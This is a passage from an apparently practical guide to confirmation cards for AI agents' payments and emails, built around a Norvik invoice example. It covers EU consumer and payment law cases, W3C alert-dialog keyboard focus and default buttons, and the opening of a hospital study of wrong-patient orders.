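Since 19 June 2026, European law has also prescribed labels for withdrawing from a contract. *Article 11a Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (Better Regulation, 2023) requires traders who sell through a website or app to offer a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or an equally clear phrase. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the consumer first gives a name, the details of the contract and an address for the receipt, then completes this confirmation dialog by pressing a second button that names the action, "confirm withdrawal".

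The European Commission lists another amendment that took effect on 27 September 2026. It adds an item to the information traders must show just before an order but doesn't change the button phrase, according to the updated article published by Better Regulation.

### Can the rest of the page rescue a vague button?

In July 2018 a German consumer, called B. in the court papers, used Booking.com to choose four double rooms at the Goldener Anker hotel for five nights the following year. He clicked "I'll reserve", entered the guests' names and clicked "complete booking". He never turned up, and the hotel billed him €2,240 in cancellation fees.

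The local court in Bottrop had to decide whether the button label "complete booking" made it clear to B. that he would have to pay. Another German court had looked at the whole ordering process in such cases, so prices and other text on earlier screens could help clarify a vague label. The Bottrop judges doubted this approach and asked the European court about it.

In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that only the words on the button count. The court relied first on the text of Article 8(2), which requires the button to carry the phrase. It also reasoned that consumers should be able to tell when they are taking on an obligation without having to infer it from the circumstances. The hotel's interests did not change this conclusion, because changing the words on a button places very little burden on a trader.

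The court did not decide whether B. owed the €2,240. It left the Bottrop judges to determine whether German speakers necessarily associate the word "booking" with having to pay. If they don't, "complete booking" is ambiguous and does not meet the legal requirement. The Bottrop judges had already noted that people also use the word for free reservations.

A designer can test a card against the ruling by covering everything except the buttons and asking what each one does. "Continue" and "Yes" fail because neither mentions a payment. In the Revlon case, the Citibank employee clicked YES to continue past a warning with a different transaction in mind.

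A label can pass this test without showing the amount. "Order with obligation to pay" reads the same whether the order costs €18.40 or €1,840.00, so it would fail the test applied to Citigroup's warnings. Article 8(2) ensures that people know a click will cost them money, but leaves the amount to the text above the button. An agent's card can show both with "Pay €1,840.00". A shop should take legal advice before adding a price to its button, since the directive allows "only" the required phrase or its equivalent there.

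### A payment that may never fall due

Some approvals lead to a payment only if something else happens later. In the Conny case, a tenant in Germany was paying more rent than the law allowed. He used a debt recovery company's website to ask the company to reclaim the excess from his landlords. He ticked a box accepting the terms and clicked the order button. Under those terms, he would owe the company a third of a year's rent savings only if it succeeded.

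The landlords argued that the tenant's order was invalid because the button's label did not mention payment, so the company had no authority to claim against them. The German court asked whether Article 8(2) applied when the customer might never have to pay.

The duty to label an order button applies even when payment is conditional, according to *Online orders* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. Fratini and Lo Tauro (2024) report in *A 'conditional payment' is still a payment* that the court noted the opposite reading would let a trader delay the information until payment fell due, when the customer could no longer abandon the order. The duty applied even though the terms the tenant had accepted mentioned the fee.

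This helped the landlords less than they had hoped, because the rule protects consumers, who may still choose to confirm an order that does not bind them. Under German law, such a contract is formed only if the trader labels the button properly, which is harder to reconcile with letting the tenant confirm it. The Advocate General, who advises the court, suggested that the German judges interpret the national rule to respect the consumer's wishes if they could.

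Conny is the most instructive of these cases for agents, because users often approve an action that the agent will take later, and only if certain conditions are met. A button labelled "Watch this price" would mislead users if the agent then bought the item as soon as the price dropped. The label "Buy if the price falls to €300.00" makes the purchase clear while the user can still refuse it.

### Boxes that start ticked

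Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to get the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price, such as insurance added to a flight. If the trader instead relied on a default option that the consumer had to reject, such as a pre-ticked box, the consumer can claim the extra payment back. This remedy is narrower than the one in Article 8(2), because it refunds the extra without cancelling the main purchase. Similarly, under Article 27, a person who receives goods they did not order and does not respond has not consented to pay for them.

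A better-known judgment on ticked boxes concerned a prize draw rather than a payment. The German company Planet49 ran the draw on the website dein-macbook.de in September 2013. Under the name and address fields were two checkboxes. The first was empty, and people had to tick it to take part, which allowed sponsors to contact them with advertising. The second was already ticked and allowed Planet49 to place cookies that would track the person's visits to advertisers' websites.

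A German consumer federation sued. The higher regional court in Frankfurt accepted the preticked second box because users would realise that they could untick it. In *Verbraucherzentrale v. Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, holding that consent requires active behaviour and that leaving a tick in place is not active. The court also noted that when somebody submits a form with a box still ticked, nobody can tell whether they agreed with the text, failed to read it or never noticed the box. The same is true of any dialog with a preticked box.

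Planet49 had also argued that people accepted the cookies by pressing the button to enter the draw. The court disagreed, because consent has to be specific, and wanting to win a prize does not show that a person wants tracking. It added that a website must tell users how long the cookies will operate and whether third parties can access them. The judges did not rule on whether a company may make advertising consent a condition of entry, because the German court had not asked.

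### Extras and standing permissions on the card

Suppose the assistant has drafted the notice to Norvik and suggests attaching a copy of last year's price agreement. If the card offers this second file with a checkbox, the reasoning in Planet49 implies that the box should start empty. If the agent ticks the box in advance and the employee sends the email, the company has no evidence that anybody considered the file.

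The drawback is that the employee may forget to tick the box for a file Norvik needs. That mistake is easy to fix with a second email, but a file sent by accident can't be taken back. Files the employee has already asked to send don't need a checkbox. If the request was to send Norvik the payment notice as an attachment, that file belongs in the effect statement, because an empty box would only make the employee ask for it twice.

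When the employee ticks the box, the button should change from "Send email with 1 attachment" to "Send email with 2 attachments". Otherwise the label won't match the email that will be sent.

The monthly paper order has its own confirmation card, so the invoice payment doesn't need a checkbox for it. The consumer rules are a sensible checklist for what to put on that card, even though this buyer is a company. If the card shows "€45.00 a month" but omits a 12-month minimum term, it doesn't show the buyer the full commitment of €540.00.

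A standing permission needs even more care, because it covers payments that nobody has seen yet. The label "Don't ask again" doesn't tell the user that the agent will send money without showing a card. The permission should be a separate decision, because an employee who pays invoice 2071 has not agreed to pay the next one. It should also state its limits, for example "Let the assistant pay Norvik without asking: account ending 6634, up to €2,000.00 a month, until 31 December." These limits apply the lessons of Planet49 on duration and of Conny on payments that depend on later events. The button could read "Allow payments until 31 December".

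### Should one button stand out?

Many dialogs give the expected answer a bright filled button and the alternative a pale outline or a plain link. European law discourages this in some settings. Recital 67 of the Digital Services Act, an EU regulation for online services, states that online platforms should not manipulate users through their interfaces. Its examples include making certain choices more visually prominent when asking for a decision, and asking for a decision repeatedly.

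A newer provision on financial services sold at a distance, quoted by Better Regulation, lists the same practice. But the Council of the European Union notes that member states have to address only "at least one" of the listed practices, so a country can choose a different one. Jakubek (2026) describes European law on such design choices as fragmented and considerably ambiguous.

These rules target businesses that profit when users choose a particular answer. An employer that installs a confirmation card gains nothing from a mistaken approval, so a bright "Pay" button there is not manipulation in the same sense. The bright button can also be defended on the grounds that nearly all requests are proper, a prominent button is quick to find, and two identical buttons side by side make it easier to hit the wrong one.

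However, the designer picks the button's colour before anyone knows whether a particular request is right. If software could tell that the Norvik payment was correct, the company would not need the card. A bright "Pay" button therefore steers people towards paying without any evidence about this payment, and it has the most effect on people who are not reading.

Approving a wrong payment and refusing a proper one also have different costs. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 payments of €1,840.00 are wrong, and that highlighting raises approval of proper requests by one percentage point and of wrong ones by five (both percentages are invented). The company would avoid about ten mistaken refusals but lose an extra €920.00 on average. Highlighting would be worthwhile only if each mistaken refusal cost more than about €93.00, which seems high when the agent can ask again. With the same percentages, highlighting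 would be worthwhile for payments of €20.00.

The experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan did not test button prominence, so the size of its effect on an agent's card is unknown. For irreversible actions, it is safer to give both buttons the same size and contrast and to leave some space between them. Highlighting the refusal button instead also lacks supporting evidence and could block proper payments. The next section covers which button the Enter key activates.

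### Tying an approval to one amount and one payee

Clear buttons are of little use if the details can change after the click. European payment law addresses this with dynamic linking. When a customer makes an electronic payment, the bank normally has to check at least two independent proofs of identity, such as possession of a registered phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 ties this check to the payment itself.

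In Norvik's case, the bank receives an order to pay €1,840.00 and tells the employee the amount and payee. The employee approves with the phone and fingerprint, which produces an authentication code specific to that amount and payee. Before paying, the bank checks that the code matches what the employee agreed to. If either the amount or the payee changes, the code becomes invalid and the employee has to approve again. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process.

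This resembles the hash that ai-tool-guard computes for a tool call, but it covers less, because the authentication code does not have to include the invoice number, the date or the message to the recipient. A confirmation card for an agent can tie the approval to every value in the call.

When an employee approves 40 supplier payments as one batch, the regulation requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees, but not to the amount each supplier receives. The code could therefore remain valid if software swapped two suppliers' amounts, because the total and the payees would stay the same. A company that lets an agent prepare batches should tie its own approval to the amount for each payee.

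Banks may skip the second proof for payees on a list of trusted recipients, for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for some corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure. An employer therefore cannot assume that the bank will show the employee the payment, so the agent's software needs its own blocking confirmation. The rule for trusted recipients is a useful precedent for standing permissions, because the customer has to pass the full identity check to create or change the list. Likewise, an agent should not be able to add Norvik to a list of payees that need no card.

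If both the company's card and the bank's app show the payment, the employee can compare them. The bank's screen is based on the order the bank received, so a mismatch would reveal that something went wrong in between.

### Secure Payment Confirmation and the Agent Payments Protocol

*Secure Payment Confirmation*, a specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), applies the same idea in web browsers. The customer first registers a passkey for a card or account. At checkout, the shop's page sends the browser the payee, the total and the means of payment, and the browser displays them in a window separate from the shop's page. When the customer confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, the device signs these details together with a one-time value. The bank, or another party that checks the signature, then compares the signed details with the payment it has received. If the shop has changed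 the total from €18.00 to €1,800.00 since the customer confirmed, the comparison fails.

The specification suits shop checkouts better than invoices. It identifies the payee by name, web address or both, and has no field for the recipient's account number. The browser takes the payee's name from whoever requested the payment, so it can guarantee that the customer saw "Norvik" but not that the money will go to Norvik. A card for bank transfers has to add the account number and include it in what the employee approves.

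The first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol does something similar for purchases by agents. When the user is present, they sign an approval of the merchant's cart. If the agent later swaps a product or raises the price, the approval no longer matches the cart.

When a user authorises an agent to make purchases while they are away, the description they sign can name permitted merchants and products and require that the purchase be refundable. This is closer to a standing permission than to dynamic linking, because nobody knows the final price when the user signs. If the description says "running shoes for about €100", the agent has to judge whether €118.00 is acceptable. A fixed maximum price, as suggested earlier for airline tickets, avoids this problem.

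### Whose account is it?

All these mechanisms preserve what the person approved, including any mistake in it. If a fraudster puts the account ending 9150 on an invoice and the employee approves the payment, dynamic linking makes sure the money reaches that account.

The newer Instant Payments Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/886, helps with this weakness. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee name a customer gives with the name on the receiving account before the customer authorises a transfer in euros. If the names do not match, the bank must warn the customer that the money may go to somebody else. If they almost match, it must show the name on the account. The customer can still go ahead, but a bank that has done the check properly is generally not liable if the money then goes to the wrong person.

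The agent's card should show the result of this check. If the agent works through a browser or a direct connection to the bank, the warning may reach only the agent's software, and the employee would approve the payment without seeing it. The card could include the sentence "The bank reports that the account ending 9150 is not in Norvik's name."

The check may raise a false alarm if Norvik trades under one name and holds its account under another. It may also miss fraud if a fraudster opens an account in a similar name, or sends an invoice in a name that matches the fraudulent account. Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit several payments as a package, but they would then lose the warning where an employee is least likely to study each line.

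In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on a wider Payment Services Regulation, which does not apply yet. The regulation would extend name checks beyond transfers in euros and require banks to refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank. A false invoice in Norvik's name is a different kind of fraud, so the refund rule would not remove the need to check the account carefully.

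### Who has to follow these rules

The company in the example is not a consumer, so Articles 8(2) and 22 would not protect it even if it ordered its paper online. Its confirmation card is also not a shop's order button. The table lists each legal duty separately from what designers can borrow for the card.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What an agent's card can borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Order button, Article 8(2) | Traders selling online to consumers | A button that names the payment |
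| Paid extras, Article 22 | Traders selling to consumers | Optional extras that start unticked |
| Active consent, as in Planet49 | Websites that store cookies, and organisations that rely on consent to use personal data | A separate, time-limited decision for each standing permission |
| Manipulative design, Digital Services Act | Online platforms | Approve and refuse buttons of equal weight |
| Dynamic linking, Article 5 | Banks and other payment providers | An approval that lapses if the amount or account changes |
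| Name check, Instant Payments Regulation | Banks and other payment providers handling transfers in euros | The bank's answer shown beside the account number |

If a shop runs its own assistant and a customer can place an order by pressing a button in the chat, the shop is a trader and that button presumably has to meet Article 8(2). The same reasoning applies to a railway's booking assistant, because Article 8(2) also covers passenger transport, which most of the directive leaves out. For financial services sold at a distance, EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* lists Article 22 among the articles that apply, but not Article 8(2).

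The law is less clear when a consumer's own agent presses "order with obligation to pay" on a shop's website. The shop has labelled its button correctly, but no human has read the label. The directive places its duty on the trader and does not mention the agent's supplier. Whatever a court decides about the contract, the agent's confirmation card may be the only place where the consumer learns of the obligation to pay, so it should be at least as clear as the shop's button.

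If the attachment to the Norvik email contains a self-employed supplier's bank details, privacy law treats those details as the supplier's personal data. An employee who clicks "Send email" authorises the company's assistant to act, but does not give consent on the supplier's behalf.

### The Norvik buttons

The labels below are for software that fills in every amount and number from the recorded tool call. Nobody has tested them against the alternatives.

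| Request | Vague buttons | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 2071 | "Yes" / "No" | Pay €1,840.00 | Don't pay |
| Email the notice | "Continue" / "Cancel" | Send email with 1 attachment | Don't send |
| Monthly paper order | "Accept offer" / "Maybe later" | Order paper for €45.00 a month | Don't order |
| Delete a draft | "OK" / "Cancel" | Delete draft | Keep draft |

A button labelled "Pay €1,840.00" describes the action and repeats the most important figure where the employee has to look to click. "Yes" depends on a question the employee may have skipped and looks the same on every card, while "Continue" suggests that the important decision comes later. If the agent has misread the invoice and the button reads "Pay €18,400.00", an employee who ignored the effect statement has another chance to notice. Employees may still miss the error. A Citigroup trader clicked "OK" below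 a correct total of $196 billion, though that figure was in a table rather than on the button.

The button leaves out Norvik's name because "Pay Norvik €1,840.00" would falsely reassure the user if the account belonged to someone else. The payee's name and account number belong together in the effect statement, next to the result of the bank's check.

"Don't pay" is better than "Cancel", which could mean refusing the payment, closing the card or cancelling the invoice. The employee may also want to close the card without deciding, perhaps to phone Norvik first. Closing it should leave the request open until it expires. The card can label this option "Decide later" and show the deadline next to it. For the paper order, "Don't order" is a better refusal than "Maybe later", which leaves the assistant free to ask again.

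## The alert dialog standard: keyboard focus, default button and screen readers

Only one element on the screen receives keyboard input at a time, and that element has the focus. A button with the focus responds to Enter or Space as it would to a click, so if the Norvik card opens with the focus on "Pay €1,840.00", an employee who presses either key makes the payment. The initial focus also affects what screen reader users hear or read before they decide. A screen reader is a program that reads the screen aloud or sends it to a braille display.

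The W3C, which also publishes WCAG, describes how dialogs should handle keyboard input in its ARIA Authoring Practices Guide. ARIA is a set of attributes that identify each part of a page to browsers and screen readers. The W3C states that the guide sets no formal requirements, though designers often treat it as a standard. Some of its keyboard advice follows the conventions of popular operating systems, and a designer with a good reason can depart from the guide. In *Where to Put Focus When Opening a Modal Dialog*, the accessibility specialist Roselli (2025) argues that every blanket rule about initial focus, including his own, is wrong.

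### Role, name and description

W3C's *Alert and Message Dialogs Pattern* defines an alert dialog as one that interrupts the user's work to communicate an important message and get a response, and it includes confirmation prompts as an example. The designer gives the card the role `alertdialog`, which lets browsers and screen readers treat it differently from other dialogs, for instance by playing an alert sound. The `aria-labelledby` attribute points to the visible title, which becomes the card's name, and `aria-describedby` points to the message, which becomes its description.

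When the Norvik card opens, a screen reader might announce "Approve this payment? Alert dialog. Pay Norvik €1,840.00 for invoice 2071, to the account ending 6634. You last paid this account on 3 June." It then announces whichever element has focus. The order and exact words vary between screen readers, so the designer should test the card with more than one. Without the description, a blind employee might hear only the title and a button, while a sighted colleague would see the account number immediately.

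Screen readers read a description as one unbroken string, so it works badly for long text. An employee approving a batch of 40 supplier payments would hear 40 names and amounts with nothing to mark the columns. W3C's *Dialog (Modal) Pattern* therefore advises leaving the description out if the content has lists, tables or several paragraphs, but the alert dialog pattern always calls for one. The card can satisfy both if the description covers only the effect statement, such as "Pay 40 suppliers €61,300.00 in total", and leaves out the table. If the summary itself needs a table, the ordinary `dialog` role fits better, since W3C intends alert dialogs for brief messages.

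### The page behind the card

An alert dialog is modal, so nobody can click, type or move the focus outside it while it is open. The attribute `aria-modal="true"` marks the dialog as modal for screen readers but does not block anything. W3C advises setting it only if the page's code prevents everyone from using the content behind the dialog and the page visibly obscures that content. If a designer sets the attribute but leaves the rest of the page usable, people with a mouse can keep using it, while some screen reader users can no longer perceive anything outside the dialog.

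Older pages achieve the same effect by setting `aria-hidden` on everything behind the dialog. The developer must keep the dialog outside the hidden elements. Otherwise the request appears on the screen, but screen readers skip it.

A modal card can make a payment harder to check, because an employee who wants to compare the account number with last year's invoice can't open that invoice in the same window until the card closes. The card can link to the relevant documents, or the employee can choose "Decide later" and come back. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), which AWS last updated in September 2026, avoids the problem for single decisions such as releasing new software to customers. It places the card in the conversation with the agent, gives it no dialog role and lets the employee keep using the rest of the conversation. This is safe as long as the software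 holds the tool call, because a blocking confirmation only needs to stop the agent.

W3C notes that some modal dialogs close when the user clicks outside them. On a confirmation card, such a click is probably a slip or an attempt to get back to work, so it should leave the request open and never count as an answer.

### Tab, Escape and where focus returns

In a modal dialog, Tab moves the focus to the next control and from the last control back to the first. Shift+Tab moves it the other way. W3C strongly recommends including a visible button that closes the dialog, which on the Norvik card is "Decide later". A sensible order would be a link to the invoice, "Change details", "Don't pay", "Pay €1,840.00" and "Decide later". The employee then reaches the controls for checking and correcting the payment before the button that approves it. Someone who presses Shift+Tab as soon as the card opens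 lands harmlessly on "Decide later".

Escape closes the dialog under the W3C pattern, but the designer has to decide what closing means. On the Norvik card, Escape should do the same as "Decide later". Many desktop programs treat Escape as Cancel, which would be a mistake here if "cancel" meant refusing the payment, because people press Escape to get rid of windows they weren't expecting. An agent that receives a refusal should not ask again, so the invoice might go unpaid without anyone having decided that it should.

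On a Mac, a button titled "Cancel" responds to Escape automatically, according to *buttons*, a page of Apple's developer documentation. For a button titled "Decide later" to do the same, the developer has to assign the key.

When a dialog closes, W3C advises returning focus to the element that opened it. Focus can go elsewhere if that element no longer exists or the user's next step is in another place. An agent's card may have no such element, because the agent opened it. For dialogs that open without a purposeful user action, TPGi's *The current state of modal dialog accessibility* recommends moving focus to a logical location. Cloudscape returns it to the field where the user writes to the agent. That is right for somebody who was chatting with the agent, but an employee who was halfway through a letter needs to return to the same place in it.

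### The safest button or the start of the text

W3C gives two pieces of advice on initial focus that can conflict on an agent's card. For a final step that is hard to reverse, such as a financial transaction, it says it may be advisable to start on the least destructive action. For structured content, or content so long that focusing on a button would scroll the beginning out of view, it recommends starting on fixed text at the top. If the card for the Norvik payment also listed 40 payments, both pieces of advice would apply, and W3C does not say which takes priority.

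Starting keyboard focus on a safe button saves a key press for an employee who wants to postpone the decision, and it shows sighted keyboard users where they are. On a two-sentence card, the screen reader reads the title, the description and then the button, so a blind employee hears everything relevant. On a longer card, focus starts below the text, and the employee has to go back to the top to read it.

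The safest button isn't always obvious. Roselli defines the least destructive choice as the one that leaves the user no worse off. "Don't pay" can leave the user worse off if the invoice is due today. "Decide later" changes nothing while the request has time left, so it is the better choice if the designer puts initial focus on a button.

To start at the text instead, the developer adds `tabindex="-1"` to the heading, which lets the software focus it without adding a stop to the card's Tab order. The employee can then read forwards and move through paragraphs and table rows with the screen reader's usual commands. Enter does nothing on a heading unless the dialog has a default button. The drawbacks are small. Reaching a button takes at least one more key press, and a screen reader may read the title twice, first as the dialog's name and then as the heading.

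Roselli recommends putting initial focus on the least destructive control when the user has to make a choice, and on the heading or the dialog itself when the text is long, complex or surprising. An agent's request requires a choice and may also surprise the user, so both recommendations can apply. Cloudscape puts initial focus on the heading in its one-time cards.

For an agent's card, the designer can start keyboard focus on the heading if the text needs more than two or three plain sentences, or if the card can open without the employee asking for it. "Decide later" is a reasonable starting point for a short card that the employee has chosen to open. The approve button is never a good starting point. The Norvik payment card is short enough to start on either the heading or "Decide later", but the email card has a message and an attachment to preview, so the heading suits it better. Starting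 both cards on the heading is simplest, because the same keys then do the same thing on each.

### Default button and initial focus

The default button is the one that Enter activates if the user changes nothing. It often has the initial focus too, so the two settings are easy to confuse, but in desktop software it can respond to Enter while the focus is somewhere else. If a designer puts the focus on the heading but leaves "Pay €1,840.00" as the default button, pressing Enter can still make the payment.

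Windows, macOS and iOS determine the default button differently. In Windows 7, according to Microsoft's *Command Buttons in Windows 7*, the developer assigns the default, but any command button becomes the default when the user moves to it with Tab. In a macOS alert, the first button in the developer's list appears on the far right and responds to Return, so a developer who lists "Pay €1,840.00" first makes it the default, perhaps unintentionally. On an iPhone or iPad with a keyboard attached, Return triggers the alert's "preferred action" if the developer has set one.

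A web page usually has no default button, but pressing Enter in a text field normally submits the form that contains it. If the Norvik card has a field for a note to the bookkeeper and the "Pay €1,840.00" button submits the form, an employee who types a note and presses Enter out of habit makes the payment. To prevent this, the developer can keep the note outside that form or require a separate press of the button. When a card asks the user to type a confirmation phrase, Cloudscape's rule is that Enter works only after the phrase matches.

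A tester can check all of this in a minute by opening the card, pressing Enter and then Space without touching anything else, and checking that no money moves. The tester then repeats this in every text field.

### What Apple and Microsoft recommend

In Microsoft's Windows 7 guide, routine confirmations default to proceeding, while risky actions and security decisions default to not proceeding or to the safe choice. An action with unintended consequences gets the cautious default only if those consequences are significant. The Norvik payment is a risky action, so under this guide pressing Enter would refuse it or do something equally safe. Microsoft's newer guidance for Windows apps makes the default button optional.

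An earlier version of Apple's *Alerts* suggested making Cancel the default button, so that people would have to choose another button intentionally to go ahead with a destructive action. By July 2025, *Alerts* told designers not to make Cancel the default, and to set no default if they want people to read an alert instead of automatically pressing Return. The page's change log records a revision of the guidance on default and Cancel buttons in February 2024 but gives no reason for it. Older guidance for GNOME, a Linux desktop, is similar. GNOME's *Primary buttons* rules out an irreversible action as the default and advises setting none if no button is suitable.

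Apple allows Return to confirm a destructive action that the person deliberately chose, such as emptying the Trash, because the button carries out their original intention. In the Norvik payment, the employee asked the agent to pay the invoice but didn't choose the account number, which is the detail most likely to be wrong. An agent's card should therefore count as a case where the person may not have intended what the button does.

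That leaves a choice between making refusal the default and having no default. At the earlier rate of 1 wrong payment in 100, a stray Enter that approves a payment loses €18.40 on average. If a stray Enter refuses the payment, somebody has to notice and ask the agent to try again, which could easily cost more than €18.40 if nobody notices until Norvik sends a reminder. An accidental refusal is still better than an accidental approval, because the company can fix it without anyone else's help. With no default, a stray Enter does neither, and the only drawback is that keyboard users have to move to a button before pressing it.

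It is therefore better for a dialog confirming an irreversible action to have no default button. If the software toolkit requires one, "Decide later" is safer than "Don't pay". It also fits Microsoft's phrase "the safe choice" and partly avoids Apple's objection, since an employee who presses Return without reading only postpones the decision. The employee could keep postponing it every day, however, so the card still needs its deadline and reminder.

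Microsoft and Apple also place buttons differently. Microsoft's newer guidance puts the buttons that carry out the action on the left and the safe one on the far right. Apple puts the default or most likely choice on the right and usually puts Cancel on the left. An employee who uses a Mac at home and Windows at work could approve a payment by clicking where the safe button usually is. A desktop program should follow the system it runs on. A web page can't follow both, but it can keep the same order on every card.

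### What nobody has measured

Apple and Microsoft give no experimental evidence for their advice on defaults, and no known experiment compares default buttons on an agent's confirmation card. Hossain and colleagues varied the information on the card, and Yan varied the rules for when a card appeared. In both studies, the participants' task was to answer requests. Experiments set up this way will record few accidental key presses, because nobody is writing something else when the card opens.

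A useful experiment would have people type a letter while confirmation cards open at unpredictable moments. Keyboard focus could start on the approve button for one group, on "Decide later" for another and on the heading for a third. The researchers would count the answers that came too quickly for anyone to have read the card. Some participants should use screen readers or switches, since a design that protects fast typists may cause trouble for people who rely on these tools.

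A company can collect some of this evidence itself. Roselli suggests that designers ask whether they track how quickly people close a dialog. An employee who approved a payment 0.2 seconds after the dialog opened can't have read it, and probably meant the press for something else. The software could hold such a payment and ask for approval again.

### A card that opens while someone is typing

Ordinary confirmation dialogs rarely receive a stray keystroke, because they open just after the user has chosen a command and is waiting for something to happen. An agent's confirmation card can open while the user is typing, and if it takes the focus, the next keystrokes go to the card. Cloudscape warns against putting the focus on the approve button of a risky action because a stray Enter or click could confirm it.

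Space is the more dangerous key because people press it after every word. Someone typing 40 words a minute presses it about once every 1.5 seconds. If a card opened at a random moment with the focus on "Pay €1,840.00", they would next press space 0.75 seconds later on average, which is hardly enough time to notice the card, let alone read it.

Web browsers face the same problem with their permission prompts, such as when a website asks to use the camera. Some browsers ignore clicks and key presses for a short time after a prompt appears, which also protects against websites that trick people into clicking rapidly where an "Allow" button is about to appear. But a short delay does little against typing. At 40 words a minute, a half-second delay would block the next press of the space bar only about a third of the time. A two-second delay would block it every time, but might let the following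 press through.

Delays can also make a card harder to use with assistive technology. If the software disables the buttons during the delay, a screen reader may announce them as unavailable or skip them, and it may not announce when they start to work. Some people operate a computer with a single switch, which they press when the software highlights the right control. If that control is still inactive, they have to wait for the highlight to return. A person with a tremor may hit a key by accident long after the delay has ended. A developer who wants a delay can leave the buttons visible to screen readers, ignore presses until the keyboard has been quiet for a second, and show a message explaining why an early press was ignored.

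Starting keyboard focus on the heading prevents most accidental approvals, but the employee still loses whatever they type before noticing the card. A screen reader user could also still press a button by accident. Many screen readers have a reading mode in which single letters are commands, and B commonly jumps to the next button, so typing a word that ends in "b" and then a space could press that button. With the order suggested earlier, it would be "Change details", which does no harm.

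The better solution is to leave the keyboard focus where it is. The software can show a short notice that a payment is waiting, with a "Review payment" button, and mark the notice as a polite status message. The employee can then finish the sentence and open the card when ready. There is no need to move the focus, because the agent cannot pay in the meantime and the Norvik request stays open for 24 hours.

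This also makes the card fit the assumptions of the W3C patterns again, because the employee has opened the dialog, expects it, and has a button to return to afterwards. People can overlook a quiet notice, but the software can keep it visible, list waiting requests in a fixed place and send the reminder an hour before the deadline.

If the employee holds down Enter on "Review payment", the key may keep repeating after the card opens, so the card should ignore all keys until the employee releases Enter. The second click of a double click on "Review payment" could land on whatever appears under the pointer, so the approve button should not appear there.

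### WCAG 3.3.4

W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* (2008), criterion 3.3.4 of WCAG, applies to web pages that cause legal commitments or financial transactions, change or delete data the user controls, or submit test answers. It belongs to AA, the middle of WCAG's three levels. A page meets the criterion if the user can reverse the submission, if the page checks the user's input and offers a chance to correct errors, or if the user can review, confirm and correct the information before it becomes final.

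W3C explains that people with disabilities may be more likely to make such mistakes. Someone with a reading disability may transpose digits, and someone with a motor disability may hit a key by accident. One example is a customer who gets the date wrong on a non-refundable air ticket. For data, the criterion covers losses such as a deleted file or record, and it is not meant to require confirmation for every save.

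The Norvik card has to rely on review, confirmation and correction, because the payment is a financial transaction that the employee can't reverse, and checking the user's input is a poor fit when the agent supplied the values. A card with only "Pay €1,840.00" and "Don't pay" lets the employee review and confirm the payment but gives no obvious way to correct it. W3C's example of an online order lets the customer confirm or make changes, and a "Change details" button does the same for Norvik. The button should create a new request with a new card.

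Criterion 3.3.4 may not cover the email, because sending it makes no payment and deletes nothing, even though the employee can't take back the attachment. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)* describes a stricter criterion that extends the same three options to any page where the user has to submit information. Giving the email card the same "Change details" button as the payment card would take little work.

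Meeting 3.3.4 does not make a card safe. The criterion does not mention initial focus, so a page could pass even if its card opened with focus on the approve button, where the kind of accidental key press that W3C describes could approve the action. The wording can also be as vague as the stop-sign warning at Citibank, as long as the user has some way to review the details.

### The Norvik card from the keyboard

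In the sequence below, the employee uses a screen reader and is writing to the agent about another job when the agent issues the payment call. The announcements are approximate because screen readers differ, and nobody has tested this sequence with users.

| What happens | Where the focus is | What the screen reader announces |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issues the payment call | Stays in the message the employee is writing | At the next pause: "A payment of €1,840.00 is waiting for your approval. Open until Wednesday 16:40." |
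| The employee moves to the notice with Tab | "Review payment" | "Review payment, button" |
| The employee presses Enter | The card's heading | "Approve this payment? Alert dialog", followed by the effect statement |
| The employee presses Enter again | Still the heading | Nothing, and no money moves |
| The employee reads on with the screen reader's commands | Still within the card's text | The bank's name check, then the line about recovery |
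| Tab | Link to the invoice | "View invoice 2071, link" |
| Tab | "Change details" | "Change details, button" |
| Tab | "Don't pay" | "Don't pay, button" |
| Tab | "Pay €1,840.00" | "Pay €1,840.00, button" |
| Tab | "Decide later" | "Decide later, button" |
| Tab | Back to the link | "View invoice 2071, link" |

If the employee presses Escape at any point, the card closes and focus returns to "Review payment", which remains because the request is still open. If the employee chooses "Don't pay", the software also cancels the email and returns focus to the unfinished message. The screen reader announces "Not paid. The email to Norvik will not be sent."

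After the employee presses "Pay €1,840.00", the "Review payment" button disappears. Focus moves to "Review email", the natural next step, and the screen reader announces that the employee has approved the payment. The email card should not open by itself, because if it opened with focus on "Send email with 1 attachment", an employee who pressed Enter twice would approve both requests after reading only one. With focus on "Review email", a second press opens the email card at its heading and a third does nothing.

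The request may also expire while the card is open, which removes the buttons. If the focus was on one of them, it is lost, and a screen reader user can end up back at the top of the page. The software should move the focus to the expiry message that replaces the buttons. Cloudscape also recommends adding the expiry to the conversation as a message, so that people find it in the normal reading order when they return.

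## A hospital trial: pressing one button or re-entering the details

An employee can press the pay button on the Norvik card without having read the card. Re-entry makes the person type or choose a key detail before the software will act. No known experiment compares the two designs on an agent's card, but hospitals have compared them for a related mistake, in which a clinician orders a drug or test for the wrong patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians.

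### Counting orders for the wrong patient

In an electronic ordering system, a clinician opens a patient's record and enters the order there. An order entered in the wrong record looks normal, so the hospital's logs don't show which orders were wrong. To find these errors, Adelman and colleagues searched the logs for cases where a clinician placed an order, retracted it within ten minutes, and placed the same order for a different patient within the next ten minutes.

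When they checked this measure in the summer of 2010, 170 of 223 such sequences (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers verify these events by phoning the clinicians shortly afterwards. From the 2009 records of four hospitals, Adelman and colleagues estimated 5,246 wrong-patient orders, or about 14 a day.

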